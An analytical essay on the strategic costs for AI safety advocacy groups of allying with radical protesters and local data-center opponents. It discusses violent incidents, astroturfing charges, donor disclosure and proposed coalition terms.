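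In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate 2,376 German news articles and about 225,000 reader comments for their attitude toward Fridays for Future, which organizes authorized marches. When Last Generation, which blocks roads, had received more coverage in the previous 30 days, articles were more favorable to Fridays for Future, as were comments at left-leaning outlets. Comments at right-leaning outlets were more hostile. The benefit didn't last over longer periods. These are correlations, but they should worry safety advocates who need Republican votes, because a partner's sit-in might annoy Republican voters even if it pleases Democratic ones.

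The experiments also described separately named groups, and no opponent told participants that the groups worked together. This matters a good deal in politics because, as Simpson and colleagues point out, a movement's opponents may deliberately tie moderates to radicals, which could cancel the benefit or reverse it. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates while the public can tell them apart. His main objection is that he expects the public to lump safety groups together, because the same donors often pay for the protesters and the policy experts. Separate letters keep some of the distinction that a joint letter or a shared stage weakens.

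### Firebombs, broken windows and "anti-tech extremism"

The attack on Sam Altman's house on April 10, 2026, shows that the blame can also fall on safety advocates first. The 20-year-old police arrested had written about extinction risk from AI and posted in PauseAI's online chat. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack", and people who work on AI quickly condemned it too. Many Reddit and Instagram users made jokes or asked where to contribute to bail. If PauseAI had just joined a town residents' group, the residents would have had to explain the connection to their board.

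That same month someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician to protest data-center plans, according to the report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. Safety advocates allied with local opponents would have had to explain that attack. In September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and left graffiti reading "burn the data centers". Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so the vandals evidently didn't care much about the differences among people who work on AI. Luccioni and LaCroix also mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam.

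Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke "an immune response" from the public and to let the AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminal. Pull the Plug, which partnered with PauseAI's British branch on the February march, disagrees. Its members have unfurled a banner at a dinner with an Nvidia executive and interrupted a conference. Neither action endangered anyone, but a hostile newspaper could easily run a photograph of the banner beside a photograph of Mila's windows.

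Safety organizations have also had to answer for their own people. John Sherman, the leading supporter of a broad alliance, became director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down.

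Opponents of data centers belong to hundreds of separate groups, and no central organization can condemn an attack on behalf of them all. Members of the Ypsilanti campaign also promise not to condemn one another in public, so a safety organization that joined and then publicly condemned a partner's violence, as PauseAI condemned the firebomb, would break the campaign's rules.

Officials may not distinguish among these groups either. An opinion piece in the Santa Barbara Independent cites a May 2026 report in Wired that federal agencies and police describe resistance to data centers as "anti-tech extremism". The writers, two professors at the University of California, ask in response whether the 71 percent of Americans who oppose a local data center are all extremists. That is a good answer for residents, but a safety organization with a dozen employees couldn't give it, and "anti-tech" describes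 a demand to halt superintelligence at least as closely as it describes a complaint about a well. Even peaceful groups may be harmed by the official response. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* notes that several countries have tightened their protest laws in response to climate activism.

### How much 500 phone calls are worth

Leicht argues that a senator cares little about the few thousand votes a movement's members can cast. She treats the members as a sign of what many other voters think, and that sign is less useful to her if somebody paid to produce it.

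Suppose 500 people call a legislator's office about testing AI models. If one in a hundred voters who care about an issue usually calls, she can infer that 50,000 of her constituents care about this one. But if a paid organizer found 2,500 sympathizers and persuaded a fifth of them to call, the 500 calls may represent only those 2,500 people. Leicht warns that once legislators learn of such a campaign, they may also discount calls that nobody organized. He wrote in September 2025 that senior administration officials were already tracking the donors behind AI safety groups and dismissing much of what those groups said.

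AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", and that David Sacks calls the organizations tied to them a "Doomer Industrial Complex". This fits Leicht's prediction. But the administration wants to build data centers quickly and regulate lightly, so it might well have ignored the same groups even if they had relied on small donations.

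Humans First is a better test because it was trying to organize ordinary voters. In March 2026 The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI safety groups, accused it of astroturfing, or presenting an organized, funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. The people who incorporated Humans First had day jobs at the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $12 million from the philanthropic organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. About a month later Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives and that its progressive staff would start their own organization. The Dossier treated this announcement as an admission of astroturfing.

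The grants show that Humans First had professional founders with wealthy connections, but not that Moskovitz paid for its campaign or wrote its message. In July, after the accusation, Humans First still held its day of action at 120 construction projects. The people who came either hadn't read about the donors or didn't mind. Legislators may have minded more, but nobody has measured whether they did.

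Jacob Coxon's resignation drew a similar accusation. Critics such as Sacks suspected a coordinated campaign, and RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) relays a report that a communications firm representing Eliezer Yudkowsky was helping Coxon. An email shows the firm trying to book an interview for him on September 9, the day after his post. Coxon was asked on Fox News that same day whether he had worked with any third parties, and he said, "Not at all." In Mint's *The anonymous math geek who quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety.

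Coxon may well have made the decision alone and had help afterward. There was little wrong with the help, since anyone whose post gets more than 100 million views could use some handling the calls that follow. The flat denial gave critics much more to attack than the help would have.

Members of Congress stayed interested, though. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz quotes an account of a meeting Nate Soares had arranged with one representative after the resignation. About six members of Congress came, asking basic questions such as how much time was left. Soares had previously struggled to get lawmakers' attention. Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face hack had frightened people, so the meeting can't show that suspicion about donors does no harm. It does suggest that worried legislators will listen to a group even if unfriendly ones would use its funding as an excuse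 to ignore it.

### Named donors and an anonymous one

Encode publishes a list of its supporters, which made them easy for critics to identify. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* used the list to connect Encode to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The pseudonymous newsletter writer amuse, in *Follow the Power*, added that the fund had recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. The fund is associated with Jaan Tallinn, an investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. It is fair to ask whether a donor with a stake in one AI company should fund campaigns on rules that bind all of them. The writer concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's posts.

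Pull the Plug has the opposite problem. Its organizers say an anonymous person who works in the AI industry backs it. A critic can suggest that the money comes from a company that wants to hurt a rival. Even if the backer is just a frightened engineer using their own savings, neither Pull the Plug nor the groups that march with it can disprove the suggestion unless the backer is named.

An alliance can also bring suspicion on residents' groups, because much of their influence comes from being neighbors. A town board listens to someone who lives beside the site partly because nobody is paying her to be there. Some people already say that outsiders are behind the local anger. The social network X announced that it had found a Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts, and TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that 200 of them, about one in a thousand, posted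 about data centers. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta warns against confusing the effort behind such networks with their effect. She notes that six foreign networks aimed at the 2022 midterms produced more than 700,000 tweets, and 84 percent of those tweets got no likes.

A developer could discredit local opponents much more easily by pointing to a grant from a technology donor than by pointing to a few hundred fake accounts. Suppose the residents fighting the Anthropic data center in Nova Scotia took $20,000 from a fund associated with an early Anthropic investor to hire a water expert. Even if the expert's report were excellent, the next hearing would be about the money. Some local opponents are already wary of such funding. The residents near Apex, North Carolina, who asked candidates to refuse help from AI super PACs didn't make an exception for those that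 favor safety rules.

### Attacks that would come anyway

Supporters of an alliance can reply that opponents of regulation will attack safety advocates regardless of their allies. Their best example is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and stays away from demonstrations. After Dario Amodei's essay named METR as a possible evaluator, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared the AI safety field to the "censorship industry". The paper criticized METR's chief executive for supporting open borders and METR itself for working with the RAND Corporation, a research organization that gets more than half its money from the federal government. Refusing to talk to data-center opponents would not have prevented any of these attacks.

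The same fake journalist contacted both Encode, which lobbies, and PauseAI, which marches. He wrote for an automated news site, and PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says he wanted a comment on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". The industry's hostility toward its critics predates the data-center alliance. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* discussed the subpoenas that OpenAI had already sent to nonprofits.

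The fullest study of the attacks on safety advocates is Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published by Model Republic. He collected more than 10,000 tweets with keyword searches, identified dozens of accounts that criticized safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Those he describes include calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticizing METR, and arguing that existing liability law is enough. Each became much more common after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups tied to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups such as Leading the Future. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left and considered the safety warnings hype.

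Johnston isn't a neutral source, since Tom's Hardware identifies him as the head of the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit. He searched for attacks, so his results can show who made them and when, but not how many readers believed them. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November, reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid, mostly without disclosing it, for posts that included attacks on "AI doomers". Claims about the industry's money need checking too. Innovation Council Action, a group that Sacks endorsed, promised to spend $100 million, but almost three months after its launch, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of any spending.

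The timing supports the reply, since the attacks followed a resignation and an essay about AI models. None of the attacks Johnston describes concerns an ally in a data-center fight. Safety advocates seem to attract attacks when they gain influence. But few safety organizations had joined the moratorium campaign by September, so opponents had little chance to criticize them for their allies' conduct. A true story about an ally breaking a window would probably persuade more people than a complaint about a chief executive's views on immigration.

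Comparing similar organizations would help separate the damage an alliance does from attacks that would have come anyway. Suppose a lobbying group joins a moratorium coalition, and the number of hostile articles about it rises from 10 a month to 40. If a similar group that stayed out goes from 10 to 35 over the same months, the alliance accounts for only about 5 of the 30 extra articles a month. Meetings with undecided legislators would be a better measure than articles, since a group can remain effective despite bad press if officials still meet with it. The comparison would be rough, because groups that join coalitions may already differ from those that don't.

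An experiment could measure more precisely whether an alliance makes attacks on a proposal's sponsor more damaging. Researchers would show legislative staff the same proposal for testing models, and tell half of them that its sponsor belongs to a moratorium coalition. Some people in each half would also read an attack on the sponsor. If the attack lowered support by 6 points in both halves, the alliance would have added nothing to its effect. If support fell by 6 points among staff who weren't told about the coalition and by 15 among those who were, the alliance would have made the attack considerably more damaging.

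### Terms to settle before joining

A safety organization that decides to join can reduce some of these costs in advance:

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every large donor and the amount | A damaging discovery later | Critics will quote the list, as they did with Encode's |
| Sign written terms that rule out violence and property damage | Doubt about what the partners agreed to | Strangers can still turn up and break things |
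| Publish a rule for leaving | A long public argument over whether to go | People will remember that the organization was there |
| Give no money to residents' groups | The charge that donors bought the neighbors | Poorer towns may lack lawyers and experts |

A coalition's written terms should let each partner publicly criticize the others, whether for citing a false figure on water use or for a firebombing. A safety organization that needs this freedom should ask for it before signing, and should stay out of a coalition like Ypsilanti's if the other partners refuse.

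It would be sensible for an organization to leave a coalition if a member group plans or defends violence and the other members don't expel it within, say, a week. If the organization promised instead to quit after any violence by any supporter, opponents could break up the coalition with a single provocateur. PauseAI couldn't choose who posted in its open chat, and the fake journalist shows that somebody is willing to invent people. Even a quick exit may not end the coverage. The Center for AI Safety dropped Sherman within weeks, but Transformer was still retelling the story in April 2026.

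An organization could also disclose how it finds its callers. It might tell the senator that it emailed 8,000 members and that 500 of them called her. She would probably conclude that fewer voters care than she had first thought, but she would not be surprised later to read in a newsletter who had organized the calls.
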